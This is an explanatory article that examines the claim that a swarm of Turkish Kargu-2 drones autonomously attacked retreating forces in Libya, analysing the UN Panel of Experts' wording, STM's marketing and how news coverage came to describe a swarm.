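# The claim that a swarm of Kargu drones attacked targets in Libya

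## What is a Kargu-2, and when do several drones make a swarm?

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish defence company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives at a target and blows itself up with an explosive charge. The Panel of Experts on Libya named it in one paragraph of a 548-page report in March 2021, as an example of the weapons that had pursued retreating fighters in that country's civil war. The Panel's members are independent investigators who report to the UN Security Council on breaches of the Libya sanctions. They wrote of armed drones and of weapons that could attack without a data link to their operator, but didn't mention drones exchanging information or acting together. The paragraph therefore doesn't support some later accounts, which describe an attack by a swarm of Kargu-2s.

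The swarm story combines three claims: that someone used Kargu-2s in Libya, that the drones picked and struck targets without a human decision, and that they worked as a swarm. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and confirming one does not settle the rest.

In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, who controlled the east of the country, sent his forces (which the Panel calls Haftar Affiliated Forces) to take Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey came to the government's aid. *Will drone swarms cause the next wave of civilian casualties in Libya?* (2020), a post from the American think tank New America, dates the first known Turkish airstrike in Libya to July 2019 and reports that Turkey sent 2,000 Syrian fighters about six months later. In late March 2020 the government's side began a counter-offensive, and by early June Haftar's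 forces had left the outskirts of the capital. The drone attacks that the Panel reported were part of that counter-offensive.

### From launch to dive

A Kargu-2 is a loitering munition. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) uses the term for expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target with their sensors and explode into it. An artillery crew has to know roughly where the target is before firing, but the crew of a loitering munition can launch it before looking for a target. An unmanned combat aerial vehicle, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, instead releases its weapons and flies home.

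STM's product page, *KARGU*, lists the current model, sold simply as the Kargu, with a take-off weight of 7.7 kg including the warhead, a flight time of 30 minutes, and a range of 10 km with an external antenna or 6.5 km with the antenna built into the ground unit. In June 2020, The War Zone's *Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export* gave similar figures for the model of that time: 15 pounds (about 7 kg), half an hour and around six miles. The drone had improved a good deal since 2017, when Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* reported the Kargu 2's first showing, with a range of 5 km and a flight time of ten minutes.

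One soldier can carry the drone folded, in a package a little under half a metre long, and have it ready in less than a minute. It climbs straight up and cruises at 20 metres a second. At that speed it covers the full 10 km in a little over eight minutes, which leaves about twenty minutes to search if it is not coming back. Its daylight and infrared cameras send pictures to a touchscreen on the ground. In an ordinary manual attack, the operator picks a target on the screen, the software tracks it, and the drone dives at up to 150 km/h, according to STM's sales brochure, *KARGU*. In the anti-personnel version, a proximity fuze sets off the 1.4 kg warhead close to the target and throws out 840 fragments. According to The War Zone, one burst is effective against people in an area about 20 feet (six metres) across. This small area partly explains why a buyer might want several drones at once.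 If the operator finds nothing worth hitting, the drone can fly back and land.

The War Zone described two ways of using the weapon besides manual control. In one, the operator enters the coordinates of a fixed target, and the drone flies there by satellite navigation, as a missile would. In the other, which matters most to the argument over autonomous weapons, the operator sends the drone to an area and leaves it to detect and engage a target on its own. The operator can redirect the drone or call off the attack only while the radio link holds.

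The meaning of "autonomous" therefore varies in STM's advertising. In a promotional video of April 2018, which Bode and Watts quote, the company offered the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". In that case a person has already chosen the target, or at least its location. Other sales text went further, or could be read that way. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) carried a description of a drone with "both autonomous and manual modes" and onboard machine-learning algorithms. STM's current page limits full autonomy to navigation and states that the operator performs the strike, and STM has denied that the drone can attack autonomously. Bode and Watts think STM changed the wording in response to the Panel's report, without changing the drone. The timing fits their reading, but that reading rests on comparing one piece of marketing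 with another. A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) warns that much of the public information on such weapons comes from sources close to their makers, and gives the Kargu-2 as its example of data that can serve a commercial agenda. The same caution applies to everything STM has claimed about swarms.

### What makes a swarm

A swarm is a set of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another. The New America post likewise distinguishes a swarm, in which all the drones can react to information they collectively send and receive, from a group of drones that merely fly together.

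Suppose a unit has ten Kargu-2s and wants to attack a column of trucks. It could go about it in at least three ways.

- (a) Ten soldiers each fly one drone. Each soldier watches a screen, picks a truck and orders the dive.
- (b) The soldiers send all ten drones to the same stretch of road and give up control. Each drone searches with its own camera and dives at the first thing that matches what its software looks for. It has no link to the soldiers or to the other nine.
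- (c) The ten drones share data. One finds a truck and transmits its position, the others leave that truck alone and take different ones, and if gunfire brings down one drone another takes over its target.

Only (c) is a swarm. If nine of the ten unlinked drones were removed, the tenth would fly exactly as before. Two of them may dive at the same truck while another truck drives off untouched. The ten soldiers at the controls may coordinate a lot, by shouting or by radio, but their drones don't coordinate with each other. All three cases might look the same to people on the road, and the unlinked drones might well be the most frightening, since no human is choosing the targets.

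Writing for STM's own think tank, Kaderli (2019), in *SÜRÜ İHA SİSTEMLERİ* ("Swarm UAV Systems"), defines a swarm more broadly, as many drones cooperating on a task under either distributed or central control. Under distributed control, the drones communicate with one another and make decisions themselves. Under central control, they have no link to one another, and an operator gathers information from each and assigns the tasks. By this definition, a single operator who divided the column among ten drones in advance would also have a swarm. The choice of definition makes no difference to the Libyan paragraph, because the Panel described neither a link between drones nor anyone dividing up the targets.

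Flying in formation doesn't make drones a swarm either. Intel flew 1,218 drones at once over the 2018 Winter Olympics. STM's think-tank article *Drone Ordusu Cepheye Gidiyor* ("The Drone Army Is Going to the Front") explains that the drones in such shows follow a prewritten program while an operator controls them from a central computer. It also describes a flight of 30 small drones by researchers at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, in which each drone reported its position to the others and could warn them of an obstacle. A spectator could hardly tell the two kinds of display apart. Writers also use the word "swarm" loosely even when they know the difference. New America's post opens by calling a Turkish attack in Idlib, Syria, on 1 March 2020 a "drone swarm attack", but doesn't say whether those drones exchanged any information.

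Autonomy concerns how much a weapon relies on its operator, while coordination concerns how drones work together. A weapon can have either without the other. Much of the confusion over Libya comes from treating a swarm as a more advanced stage of autonomy.

| | Drones do not exchange data | Drones share data and divide targets |
|---|---|---|
| **A person orders the strike** | Ten soldiers flying ten Kargu-2s | Twenty linked Kargus attacking on one operator's command |
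| **The weapon selects and strikes by itself** | One Harpy, or ten unlinked Kargu-2s in an autonomous mode | A swarm that attacks with no human order |

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition for destroying radars. According to Watts and Bode's companion catalogue, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), it flies to a designated area, searches for radio frequencies its users specified beforehand, and can home in on a matching signal without immediate supervision. Many people therefore count it as an autonomous weapon, although Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. A Harpy can do all of this alone. The twenty linked Kargus are also a real case, from a test in January 2026.

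The Panel wrote that certain weapons needed no data connection between operator and munition, but we can't infer from this whether the munitions were linked to each other. If anything, a swarm needs more radio traffic than a single drone, because its members have to keep exchanging data after the operator disconnects.

### What STM promised and what it showed

STM was nonetheless advertising swarms at the time, which makes the later mix-up easier to understand. In February 2019 Kaderli wrote that the company planned to use the Kargu and two of its other drones in groups. That May, at the IDEF arms fair, STM presented what its think tank called the first examples of a multi-drone operation, with twenty-some Kargus. On 17 July 2019 the company posted a YouTube video titled "Kargu - The Kamikaze Drones Getting Ready For The Swarm Operation". It shows several Kargus flying in formation, but not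 finding targets, dividing them up and striking. The title also describes the drones as still preparing for the swarm operation.

Accounts of these plans give two numbers, 20 and 30. The 30 comes from Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (12 September 2019), which reported that 30 upgraded Kargus were due to join the Turkish armed forces and could destroy a whole brigade and a warship. In the article, STM's general director, Murat İkinci, described something like a swarm, in which each drone in a squadron would have its own mission and another would take over if one failed or came under attack. But the article is unreliable on technical detail, since it also attributes to him a weight of "less than 70 kilograms each", about ten times the real figure.

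The 20 is a swarm size. STM's press release of 20 June 2020, *AA TOURS STATE OF THE ART TURKISH UAV MAKER* (2020), says the Kargu had been working "as part of a swarm of up to 20 platforms" since exercises began in 2019. (OSTİM, the industrial zone in Ankara where STM builds the drones, has "more than 20".) But the same release says that STM was still improving the swarm algorithms and that KERKES, a project meant to let the swarm function in any environment, was unfinished. Only after that project would the company be able to offer the Turkish armed forces Kargus with "full swarming abilities", in approximately 12 to 18 months.

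Counted from June 2020, that means between June and December 2021. The attacks in the Panel's paragraph date from the spring of 2020. Reporters at the time also described the swarm as unfinished. The War Zone wrote that the technology was in development and that it was unclear how closely STM meant to network the drones. Turkish Minute's *Turkish army to receive 500 swarming drones with facial recognition feature*, relaying a Forbes report, called swarming a "forthcoming addition", although its headline described the drones as already swarming. In June 2021, Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* cited STM as saying that the drone had swarming capabilities that let up to 20 work together, without the earlier caveat that these were still in development.

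None of this strictly rules out an experiment in Libya. STM had flown groups of Kargus in exercises by then, and it said in the same release that the drone had "benefited greatly from field use". Its weapons had reached a country under an arms embargo, so it would have had reason to keep quiet about a trial there. Still, manufacturers usually err towards calling a product finished too early, and STM was calling this one unfinished three months after the attacks began.

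STM (2025) first released footage of a Kargu swarm attack on 24 July 2025, during that year's IDEF fair. In it, six Kargus take off together, fly in formation and communicate in real time. After detecting a mock enemy vehicle and a group of mock personnel, they split up. Three with anti-personnel warheads dive towards the personnel, and three with armour-piercing warheads dive towards the vehicle. They divide the targets as in example (c), but with six drones instead of ten.

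STM moved on to live warheads in 2026, according to its own accounts, which are the source for everything described here. On 27 January STM (2026) announced a test at a firing range in Polatlı, near Ankara, in which 20 Kargus flew to the area under one operator, divided themselves among three targets and struck simultaneously when the operator gave a single command. STM called it Türkiye's first swarm test with live ammunition, and the first time its own swarm drones had flown in a test with live detonations. On 20 May, according to STM (2026), another 20 attacked targets at EFES-2026, a large military exercise near İzmir. The general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, spoke afterwards of "fully autonomous destruction of targets". The company reported that a single operator had controlled the launch, but did not say who, if anyone, ordered the strike. On its product page, it still describes the operator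 as performing every attack.

It is less clear whether STM has delivered a working swarm to any customer. Its product page now lists swarming as a Kargu capability, and by May 2026 the company said 15 countries used the drone, but its releases on the 2025 and 2026 demonstrations announced no such delivery. Janes, the defence publisher, reported a first sale to a European NATO country, which STM confirmed in mid-January 2026. That contract covers fitting Kargus to armoured vehicles and linking them to the buyer's battle-management software.

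## What does the UN report say about the Kargu-2?

The Panel of Experts came across the Kargu-2 while tracing illegal arms shipments. The UN Security Council created the Panel under a 2011 resolution to monitor its sanctions on Libya, which include an arms embargo, an asset freeze and a travel ban. The Panel was still reporting on them in May 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). Sending a Kargu-2 to Tripoli breaches the embargo whether a soldier steers the drone, it picks its own target, or it is never used.

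The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) covers 25 October 2019 to 24 January 2021 and calls the arms embargo "totally ineffective". The famous sentences about the Kargu-2 are in paragraph 63, part of a short history of how the illegal weapons changed the war. The drone is also listed in Table 4, among illegal transfers to the government's side, and has its own page in Annex 30.

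### How the Panel worked

COVID-19 restricted the six experts' travel. They mention one visit to Libya, in late November 2020, nearly six months after Haftar's forces had left the outskirts of Tripoli. Their rules called for genuine documents, physical evidence and their own observation, and for several independent sources when they could not inspect something themselves. They accepted social media material as evidence only if it was corroborated. They left out a source's name when including it would have put someone in danger, and stored the evidence in a secure UN archive. Turkey either did not answer their questions about arms shipments or answered without detail.

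The Panel could be precise when it had the evidence. It reported that an air strike killed 30 cadets at Tripoli's military academy on 4 January 2020, and annexed a Libyan inspection report that matched the fragments to a Chinese-made Blue Arrow 7 missile. It was more cautious about the deaths of 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June. It had images proving heavy explosive attacks on the area, but declined to identify the weapon because the images' resolution was too low.

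The paragraphs on the Kargu-2 contain nothing of this kind. This is not very surprising, because the Panel's strictest checklist, which required at least three types of source, was for explosive attacks on civilians, and the Kargu-2 passage is background about attacks on fighters and supply columns. Still, the absence means we shouldn't read paragraph 63 as the result of an investigation into a particular strike.

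We also can't tell what evidence the Panel had for its account of the Kargu-2. The nearest thing to a source is footnote 43, which lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the Panel's own continuing analysis, and social media commentary. That footnote is attached to the heading above paragraph 60, "Impact on conflict dynamics", and so covers six paragraphs on subjects ranging from frigates to military advisers. In paragraph 63, the Panel cited a news article for the announcement of the offensive and a confidential source for the jamming of Haftar's drones. The two sentences between these, about the Kargu-2 and its class, have no footnote, only a pointer to Annex 30. The Panel could have taken its account of the drone attacks from social media, and a military source could have confirmed it, but the footnotes don't establish either.

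A French-language critique, Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, objects that without sensors to intercept the drones' radio traffic, the Panel could hardly have known that they were flying fully autonomously. The article exaggerates in calling the report essentially based on testimony and social media, since the Panel also used satellite images, shipping and aviation databases, and official documents. But none of these would normally show whether a drone had a live link to its operator when it dived. The people who launched it would know, and the Panel's confidential military sources may have included some of them, but readers cannot check this.

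### Paragraph 63, phrase by phrase

The paragraph opens with the offensive that the government's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced on 27 March 2020. Turkish frigates and anti-aircraft guns protected the government's ground units from air attack. Bayraktar TB2s and probably Ankas, another type of Turkish armed drone, gathered intelligence. Turkish-supplied howitzers and rocket launchers supported the breakout from Tripoli. The paragraph then describes the retreat.

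The Panel wrote that supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged". "Engaged" means attacked, whether or not the attack succeeded. We can't tell from "remotely" whether a person was at the controls, because the Panel used "remote" for air attack in general in the next two paragraphs.

The Panel described the attackers as "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". Because of the "or", this description would be true even if TB2s, which release their weapons on an operator's command, had carried out every attack. But in paragraph 64 the Panel used "and", writing that retreating units suffered "continual harassment from the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Panel therefore seems to have believed that both kinds of weapon attacked the retreating forces, though it did not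 say which kind carried out any particular attack.

Even so, the claim is about a class of weapons, and the Kargu-2 is only the Panel's example. The Panel wrote "such as the STM Kargu-2", followed by "and other loitering munitions". Table 4 lists one of those others, the Harpy. The last phrase is ambiguous. The Panel may have meant that all loitering munitions are lethal autonomous weapons systems, or it may have been adding other munitions that are not. It did not define "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the passage, and it called the Kargu-2 simply a "loitering munition" in Table 4 and the title of Annex 30. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints a June 2021 article from The Verge in which James Vincent reported that some experts objected to the news stories for copying this unclear wording.

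The report became famous for its next sentence, which states that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. "Programmed" can naturally mean either that someone set up these particular drones to attack on their own or that their software allowed it. And a weapon that didn't require a data link may still have had one. Vincent likewise found it unclear whether the attacks took place without connectivity.

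The Panel summed this up as "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". "Find" implies that the weapon also searches for its target, which goes further than the coordinates-based "fire-and-forget" in STM's 2018 video. But a weapon can have a capability that nobody uses, so the phrase doesn't show that this one was used.

The official French translation, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Rapport final du Groupe d’experts sur la Libye* (2021), is less careful here. It states that the weapons "étaient donc réellement en mode d'autoguidage automatique" (were therefore really in automatic self-guiding mode), which changes a capability into a state that the drones were in. Anyone reading the French would reasonably conclude that the Panel had described autonomous attacks, but the report's original language is English.

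In this passage, the Panel did not say how many Kargu-2s there were, although in Table 4 it counted six Hawk missile systems, twelve Korkut anti-aircraft guns and four frigates. It did not identify any place where a Kargu-2 struck, any convoy that one hit or any unit that launched one. It also did not say whether Turks or Libyans operated them.

The report also described no coordination between drones. It came closest in paragraph 64, where the Panel credited the new technologies with "concentrated firepower" and called armed drones and autonomous weapons "a highly effective combination" against Haftar's air defences. The first phrase refers to all the new equipment on the government's side, and the second to using two types of weapon together, as an army combines tanks and infantry. The word "swarm" does not appear in paragraphs 63 to 65 or in the Kargu-2's row in Table 4.

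Annex 30 is a single page titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The Panel explained that its infographics hold the details and evidence of the major embargo violations, so this page documents a transfer. Any specification on such a page would describe what STM was selling rather than what anyone did with the drone in Libya. That includes swarming, which STM was already advertising.

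### When did the attacks happen?

The Panel did not date any of the drone attacks on the retreating forces. The only date in paragraph 63, 27 March 2020, is the day Serraj announced the offensive. The attacks came "subsequently", after the breakout from Tripoli had forced Haftar's forces to retreat. According to the Panel's summary, the government regained the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital by early June, so the attacks most likely took place in the spring or early summer of 2020.

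Table 4 has another date for the Kargu-2, 27 May 2020. These are some of the entries around it:

| Weapon supplied to the government's side | Date identified | State named as responsible | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firtina 155 mm howitzer | 21 March 2020 | Turkey | Carried by the ship Bana |
| Harpy loitering munition | 6 April 2020 | None | None |
| Anka armed drone | 19 April 2020 | Turkey | Over 80 per cent confidence, from images of wreckage |
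| Kargu-2 loitering munition | 27 May 2020 | Turkey | None |
| T-122 Sakarya rocket launcher | 18 July 2020 | Turkey | None |

The date in each row is the one on which the transfer was "identified", and this can be long after the weapon arrived. The Bana unloaded its howitzers in Tripoli on the evening of 28 January, more than seven weeks before the date in the table. The Sakarya is a still clearer case. In paragraph 63 it supports the breakout from Tripoli, yet the table dates its identification to 18 July, when Haftar's forces had been gone from the city's outskirts for over a month. So 27 May is neither the date of a Kargu-2 strike nor the earliest date on which there could have been one. If the entry is right, a Kargu-2 had reached Libya by then. (The French table heads the column simply "Date", which hides the difference.)

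The row is still the report's firmest statement about the Kargu-2. In it, the Panel found that Turkey had transferred the drone to Libya in breach of the embargo, and referred to an annex for the evidence. The blank under "Remark" doesn't weaken the finding, since several other entries also have no remark. However, the finding covers only the transfer and doesn't show whether anyone fired the weapon.

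Later writers have also dated the attack a year late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites the Panel for the claim that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces "in Libya in 2021", which is the year of the report. The two sides signed a ceasefire on 23 October 2020, so the mistaken date puts the attack after the campaign it was part of had ended.

### "These suffered significant casualties"

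The belief that the Panel reported heavy loss of life from these weapons comes from paragraph 64. After describing the harassment of the retreating units, the Panel wrote that the armed drones and autonomous weapons were proving highly effective in defeating the Pantsir S-1, a truck-mounted air-defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar. The next sentence begins "These suffered significant casualties". In his article for The Verge, Vincent took "these" to mean Haftar's forces and reported that they had suffered significant casualties as a result of the attacks.

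The grammar doesn't support his reading. The Panel had just mentioned the Pantsir systems, and the sentence continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role to avoid GNA-AF jamming". GNA-AF are the government's forces. The phrase fits a Pantsir, which can track aircraft with its cameras without transmitting on its radar, but it makes no sense for retreating infantry. The next sentence is about the removal of "the Pantsir S-1 threat". "Casualties" is admittedly an odd word for machines, and crews presumably died with some of them, but the Panel was describing the loss of air-defence systems.

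The French translator shared Vincent's reading. In the French version, "these forces" lost a large number of fighters, even when "these systems" were in the passive role. The translator had to use two subjects where the English has one, which suggests that the English sentence doesn't really work if it is about soldiers. The translation is also unreliable in the next paragraph, where it has the government's side deploying MiG-29 and Su-24 jets in May 2020, whereas the Panel listed the MiG-29s among Russia's transfers to Haftar.

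Even if the French translator and Vincent were right that the Panel meant dead soldiers, it would not follow that Kargu-2s killed them. The Panel credited armed drones and autonomous weapons jointly, and the autonomous weapons included more than the Kargu-2. Harpies, which are designed to destroy radars, may well have destroyed some of the Pantsirs, at least when the Pantsirs had their radars switched on. The government was also firing howitzers and rockets in the same campaign, which Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London whom Vincent cited, thought made it even harder to attribute casualties to any one system.

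## How did the word "swarm" enter the news coverage?

On 7 June 2021 Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, wrongly said the Panel had reported "so-called swarm attacks" in Libya. Few other journalists made this mistake. Most left swarms out or mentioned them only as something STM said the Kargu could do. But the phrase "Turkish drone swarm" had already been in use for more than a year, beginning with coverage of Syria.

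### The "swarms" over Idlib

At the end of February 2020, Turkey began a series of drone strikes on Syrian government forces in retaliation for the killing of 33 Turkish soldiers. Selcan Hacaoglu of Bloomberg wrote that Turkey had "deployed swarms of killer drones". On 2 March, Small Wars Journal (2020) reprinted the opening of that story under its original headline, *Turkey's Killer Drone Swarm Poses Syria Air Challenge to Putin*. Hacaoglu's source was an unnamed senior official in Turkey, who had reason to make the strikes sound new. The official called the operation a military innovation and claimed that no country had ever commanded the air over so large an area with drone swarms.

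The story gives little support to the word. Hacaoglu described "dozens of the remotely-controlled aircraft", so people were flying them. The strikes were supposedly coordinated, but officers can coordinate pilots without the aircraft exchanging data. The South China Morning Post ran the same text as *Turkey strikes back in Syria with swarms of killer drones*. The Kyiv Post later wrote, in *Ukraine takes note as Turkey opens new chapter in drone warfare*, of a "Turkish drone swarm" that had used MAM-C and MAM-L munitions, which are small laser-guided weapons that a drone releases at a target. So the Idlib "swarm" was simply a large number of reusable armed drones.

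New America applied the word to Libya on 5 March 2020, three weeks before the government's offensive began, in a post that asked readers to imagine both sides in the war with "military grade drone swarms". This was speculation about the future. The post named the Bayraktar TB2 as the drone that Turkey mainly used in Libya. None of the 2021 articles on the Kargu-2 discussed below refers to this post or to Bloomberg's story, so any influence is a guess. At most, coverage of Idlib had made "swarm" a familiar word for many Turkish drones used at once.

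### Late May 2021

The Panel's report came out in March 2021, but the press didn't notice its mention of the Kargu-2 for about two months. Accounts differ on who noticed it first. Steve Trimble, in Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, credited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine on nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. Gizmodo credited New Scientist, and so did *Deadly Drones Act Alone*, an item in an AI newsletter. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credited both Zachary Kallenborn, who wrote the Bulletin's article, and David Hambling, who wrote New Scientist's. The Bulletin was probably first, because RT said on 28 May that Kallenborn's article had appeared the previous week, while Gizmodo, also writing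 in late May, said New Scientist's story had appeared that week.

Kallenborn wrote about swarms in that article as a general danger. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported his warning that communication between drones "creates risks of cascading error". If one drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one and passes that on, the others may attack it too. In June, George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) quoted what he considered the only real question left about Libya, which was not about whether the drones had worked together: "Did one KARGU-2 operator decide to use the autonomous operation against humans?"

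Still, the Bulletin's article presented readers with both a Libyan attack and a discussion of swarms. Gizmodo kept the two apart, describing an attack by one Kargu-2 and adding, in a passage on what STM was selling, that several could be linked to form a swarm.

RT, the Russian state broadcaster, was less careful with the word. A mirror copy of RT's *Autonomous drones may have 'hunted down' and attacked troops in Libya* (2021) gives the time of publication as the evening of 28 May. RT wrote that Haftar's fighters were retreating from Tripoli "when they ran into a swarm of terrifying aerial opponents". This is surely a figure of speech, because the next sentence divides the opponents into ordinary drones and autonomous weapons, and the article never mentions drones communicating with each other. RT was also more cautious than many outlets about autonomy, noting that the drones might have been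 in contact with human controllers. But the sentence containing "swarm" begins "According to the report", so a reader who took the word literally would naturally think it came from the UN.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun*, published on 29 May, mentions only "a drone", not a swarm. It quotes Kallenborn at some length. He had written that such an event would represent "a new chapter in autonomous weapons", in which they fight and kill people "based on artificial intelligence". His concern was a machine choosing to kill, which would apply equally to one drone or fifty. Nine days later, Voice of America used the same phrase about something else.

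### Early June, and STM's sales talk

The Independent published its story no later than 1 June, when the Armenian news site 1lurer.am (2021) reprinted it. The story describes a single drone attacking retreating soldiers in Libya. Further down, it says that, according to STM, the Kargu "has swarming capabilities to allow 20 drones to work together", and it closes with Kallenborn's warning about errors spreading through a swarm. Each statement is defensible on its own, except that the story presents swarming as a finished capability when STM was still developing it at the time of the attacks. But the mention of swarming comes only a few lines after the Libyan attack, and The Independent did not tell readers that the Panel had reported no swarm in Libya.

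Asia Times then assembled a story from The Independent, NPR and the Bulletin, which it listed at the end. It copied the sentence about 20 drones nearly word for word. Its picture caption describes a quadcopter that can kill autonomously "in league with up to 20 other drones", which makes up to 21 in total, while STM had claimed a swarm of up to 20.

The American magazine Reason opened its article *Autonomous 'Slaughterbot' Drones Reportedly Attack Libyans Using Facial Recognition Tech* with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of small drones hunt down particular people by their faces. It suggested that this fiction "may have taken a step towards reality" in Libya. Near the end, after quoting the Panel, it reported that Kargus can operate as a coordinated swarm of 30 that advanced air defences cannot stop.

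Reason took its description of the drones from the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet, which had quoted STM's chief executive, Murat İkinci. It also gave their weight as "less than 70 kilograms each", the same mistake Daily Sabah made in September 2019 when it reported on a coming delivery of 30 Kargus. Two reporters are unlikely to make such an odd error independently, so Reason's figures probably go back to the same remarks by İkinci, and its swarm of 30 may have started out as the size of a delivery. İkinci's remarks were sales talk from before the war's decisive months, and Reason did not present them as an account of what had happened in Libya.

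The larger news organisations mostly did not describe a swarm. Joe Hernandez's story for NPR, which Connecticut Public carried under a headline beginning *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, is about one drone. So is The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, published on 3 June 2021.

### The Voice of America story

Voice of America's *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells* (2021), by Jamie Dettmer, opens by reporting that Western experts are assessing whether "an autonomous drone" killed people in Libya without a human directing it. The second paragraph also refers to a single drone. Three paragraphs later, Dettmer writes that "according to the U.N. report" Kargu-2s had "launched so-called swarm attacks" on Haftar's militias in March 2020, and that this was the first time AI-equipped drones had carried out a successful attack.

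The Panel didn't report a swarm or say that the attack was the first of its kind. The claim that it was the first resembles what Kallenborn had written, but he had made it conditional on someone having died in an autonomous attack. The word "so-called" suggests that Dettmer thought he was repeating somebody else's term, though he didn't say whose.

He then attached the swarm to the Bulletin as well. According to him, the magazine worried that "lethal swarm attacks" by AI drones, if they had happened, would mark a "new chapter in autonomous weapons". The "new chapter" is Kallenborn's phrase, but the condition about swarms is not his. In the passage that Axios quoted, the new chapter begins when weapons kill people on the basis of artificial intelligence. Dettmer replaced this with swarm attacks, and a reader would conclude that the UN and the Bulletin had both written about a swarm in Libya.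 (The "if" also sits badly with the earlier paragraph, where the attacks are simply what the Panel found.)

Dettmer probably wrote without the Panel's report in front of him, or consulted it only briefly. He wrote that the Panel had issued it "last week", but it was dated 8 March and had been public since that month. The news coverage, including the stories from NPR and The New York Times, appeared in the week before 7 June. He may have meant only that the report had become news, but the wrong date and the mention of a swarm, which is not in the report, together suggest that he was working from other journalists' articles.

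There are several places where he could have picked up the word, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The word most likely came from a mixture of STM's advertising and Kallenborn's article. Dettmer quoted the Bulletin on how computer vision programs learn to recognise school buses, tractors and tanks, so he had seen at least a good part of what Kallenborn wrote. Two paragraphs after the "new chapter" remark, he reported that the Kargu-2 has facial recognition and that, according to company executives, the drones "can swarm together overwhelming defenses". Reason had made the same two claims, with the same boast about air defences. A reporter could easily have turned this advertised ability into an account of what the drones had done.

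Dettmer may also have taken the word from RT, whose story likewise introduces the swarm with "According to the report". But the two stories share little else except their subject, and RT's most striking phrases don't appear in Dettmer's. Turkey's drone operations in Idlib are an even less likely source, because Dettmer mentioned the country's drone operations in northern Syria without calling them swarms.

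Live Science, an American science news site, had covered the drones in early June. Dettmer's first sentence closely resembles the opening of its story, so he may well have used it. But that sentence is about one autonomous drone, so the resemblance doesn't explain where the word "swarm" came from.

This reconstruction is inferred from wording, and an editor could have introduced the phrase. But at least one blogger who first described the drones' ability to swarm later remembered the Libyan attack as a swarm attack. On 28 May, REA (2021) posted about New Scientist's story and described Kargus as "designed to fly in swarms too numerous to be defended against". About a month later, New Scientist reported that Israel had used a drone swarm in Gaza. The blogger then added a note to the post that called the Libyan attack "the use of a drone swarm in warfare" and said it had not been the only one.

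### How common was the mistake?

In a Reuters column three days after Dettmer's story, Peter Apps wrote of "drones" but did not repeat the word "swarm". He did overstate their autonomy by putting "autonomous mode" in quotation marks as if the Panel had used those words. iAfrikan's *AI-powered drone deployed in Libya has possibly killed people* (2021) does not mention a swarm either. Al-Monitor, as already described, listed swarming among the Kargu's features. These bring the total to fifteen articles from 2021, not counting reprints and REA's blog.

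| Treatment of swarms | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Axios, NPR via Connecticut Public, The New York Times, Apps, Trimble, UNIDIR, *Deadly Drones Act Alone*, iAfrikan | 8 |
| A capability or a general risk | Gizmodo, The Independent, Reason, Asia Times, Al-Monitor | 5 |
| A figure of speech | RT | 1 |
| Something the Panel reported | Voice of America | 1 |

One in fifteen is not a rate for the press as a whole. These are all English-language articles, some of them copied from others, and nobody drew them at random. But they give no reason to think that the swarm attack was a common story in 2021. (*Deadly Drones Act Alone* has no swarm in its text, but the picture above it shows a group of drones flying over a field.)

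A much more common distortion was to describe the attacker as a single drone. At least seven of the fifteen in the table did so: Axios, NPR, The New York Times, Gizmodo, The Independent, Asia Times and iAfrikan. Others outside the table did the same. CNET's headline, as Slashdot relayed it, was *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*. *World in shock as "killer drone" hunts and kill on its own* (Lionel, 2021), published on 31 May, also said that the drone killed "a human target", although the Panel reported no such death.

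The Panel's wording supports neither a lone drone nor a swarm. It wrote of "systems" and "munitions" in the plural. The confusion may come from the phrase "such as the STM Kargu-2", which is singular because it names a model, as in "aircraft such as the Boeing 747". CNET made the misreading easier by shortening the quotation. The version on Slashdot omits the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the" without marking the omission, so autonomous weapons hunt down the convoys and the possibility that ordinary armed drones made the attacks is lost.

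The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes a single Kargu-2 that forces backed by the Tripoli government allegedly used to track down fleeing enemies. It dates the incident to 27 March 2020, the day the prime minister announced the offensive, but no attack is known to have taken place on that date.

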